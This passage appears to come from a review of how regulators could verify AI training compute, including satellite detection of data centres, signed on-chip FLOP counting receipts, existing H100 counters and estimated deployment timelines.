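Checking a figure can't uncover a run that the developer never declared. Erben and colleagues discuss finding such runs through identity checks on large cloud customers, maps of large clusters and protection for whistleblowers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers accounts for 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily reveal where it is.

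Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can reliably spot facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold, in 29 days. A site just small enough for satellites to miss could therefore pass that threshold in about a month, although reaching 10²⁶ operations would take nearly ten months.

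### Counting on the chips themselves

Chips that kept a trustworthy count of their own operations would reduce the need to rely on developers' records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two parts to AI chips. A guarantee processor would sit between the chip and the outside world and monitor the data and instructions passing through. A secure enclosure around the chip and processor would detect tampering and erase the secret key the processor uses to sign its statements.

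Many chips contribute to one training run, so their operation counts have to be combined. If each chip passed on a running total, some work would be counted more than once. Suppose chip A performs 100 operations and sends its results to chips B and C, which each perform 50 more and send their results to chip D. B and C would each report a total of 150, and D would add these up to 300, although the chips had performed only 200 operations.

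Signed receipts can prevent this double counting. Each chip sends its FLOP count with its outputs, in a receipt that lists the contributions of earlier chips separately, each with its own signature. If chip D receives chip A's entry twice, it recognises the duplicate and counts it once. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses FLOP counting across many chips as a detailed example of what its design could do.

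The final statement could be as brief as "this model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP", without revealing the exact total or anything about the architecture. That would address the main reason developers resist audits. But the processor would handle a great deal of sensitive data to produce the statement, so developers would have to trust that it leaked nothing. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the design to be open source, so that anyone could check it for hidden access.

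A counter on a chip would record executed operations, including recomputation and steps repeated after failures, so its total couldn't directly replace the legal figure. The total would still be an upper limit, because model operations can't exceed executed ones, but only if every contributing chip had a counter, including those that generated synthetic data.

Some of the hardware already exists. According to Ansari, H100s have counters for floating-point operations, memory access, network traffic and power. These counters are meant for finding faults, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so a determined developer might be able to falsify the readings. Nvidia's chips also offer confidential computing, which encrypts data and can verify some facts about how a chip is set up. As of April 2025, it did not yet cover jobs using several GPUs, according to Petrie and colleagues.

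Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding the missing parts. Software and firmware changes would be quickest but would depend on the limited security of existing chips. A well-timed change in voltage, for example, can make some devices accept unauthorised firmware. Adding hardware to finished chips would be slower and safer. One promising option is to replace the network card, which data must pass through on its way to other servers. Building the parts into new chips would give the best protection, but they estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development.

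They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. In April 2026, Ansari classed on-chip counting as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. The review cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If work began in 2026, the chips would therefore be widespread by the early to mid-2030s.

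The extra circuits might add little to a chip. Ansari discusses a design with 10,000 security blocks per chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. That comes to at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. A separate guarantee processor would be easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip's communication. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept 1–2% in added costs normally and 5% if regulations required it. Large runs already lose so much time to communication that a processor that noticeably slowed the network could exceed either limit.

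The 2026 reviews differ on how much depends on this technology. Ansari concludes that the tools most needed to verify international treaties, including on-chip counting, are the least developed, and lists privacy-preserving verification among those not ready for official use. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about monitoring known facilities. They expect inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and repeat runs of declared work to be enough when combined with on-chip checks, and would have the hardware switched off if doubts remained. Of the eight proposals for international agreements they examined, seven include on-site inspectors and only four include on-chip checks.

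Their approach is technically easier, but they don't assess whether governments and companies would accept such intrusive inspections. On-chip counting is most valuable where inspections would be unacceptable, such as between rival states. For domestic rules, Ansari suggests starting with the existing counters at cooperative providers and keeping the sealed processors for cases that need stronger proof. The counters could already give a regulator a second measurement to compare with cloud bills. Hardware measurements at Nvidia provided a similar check when they exposed a training job whose reported utilization was three times too high.
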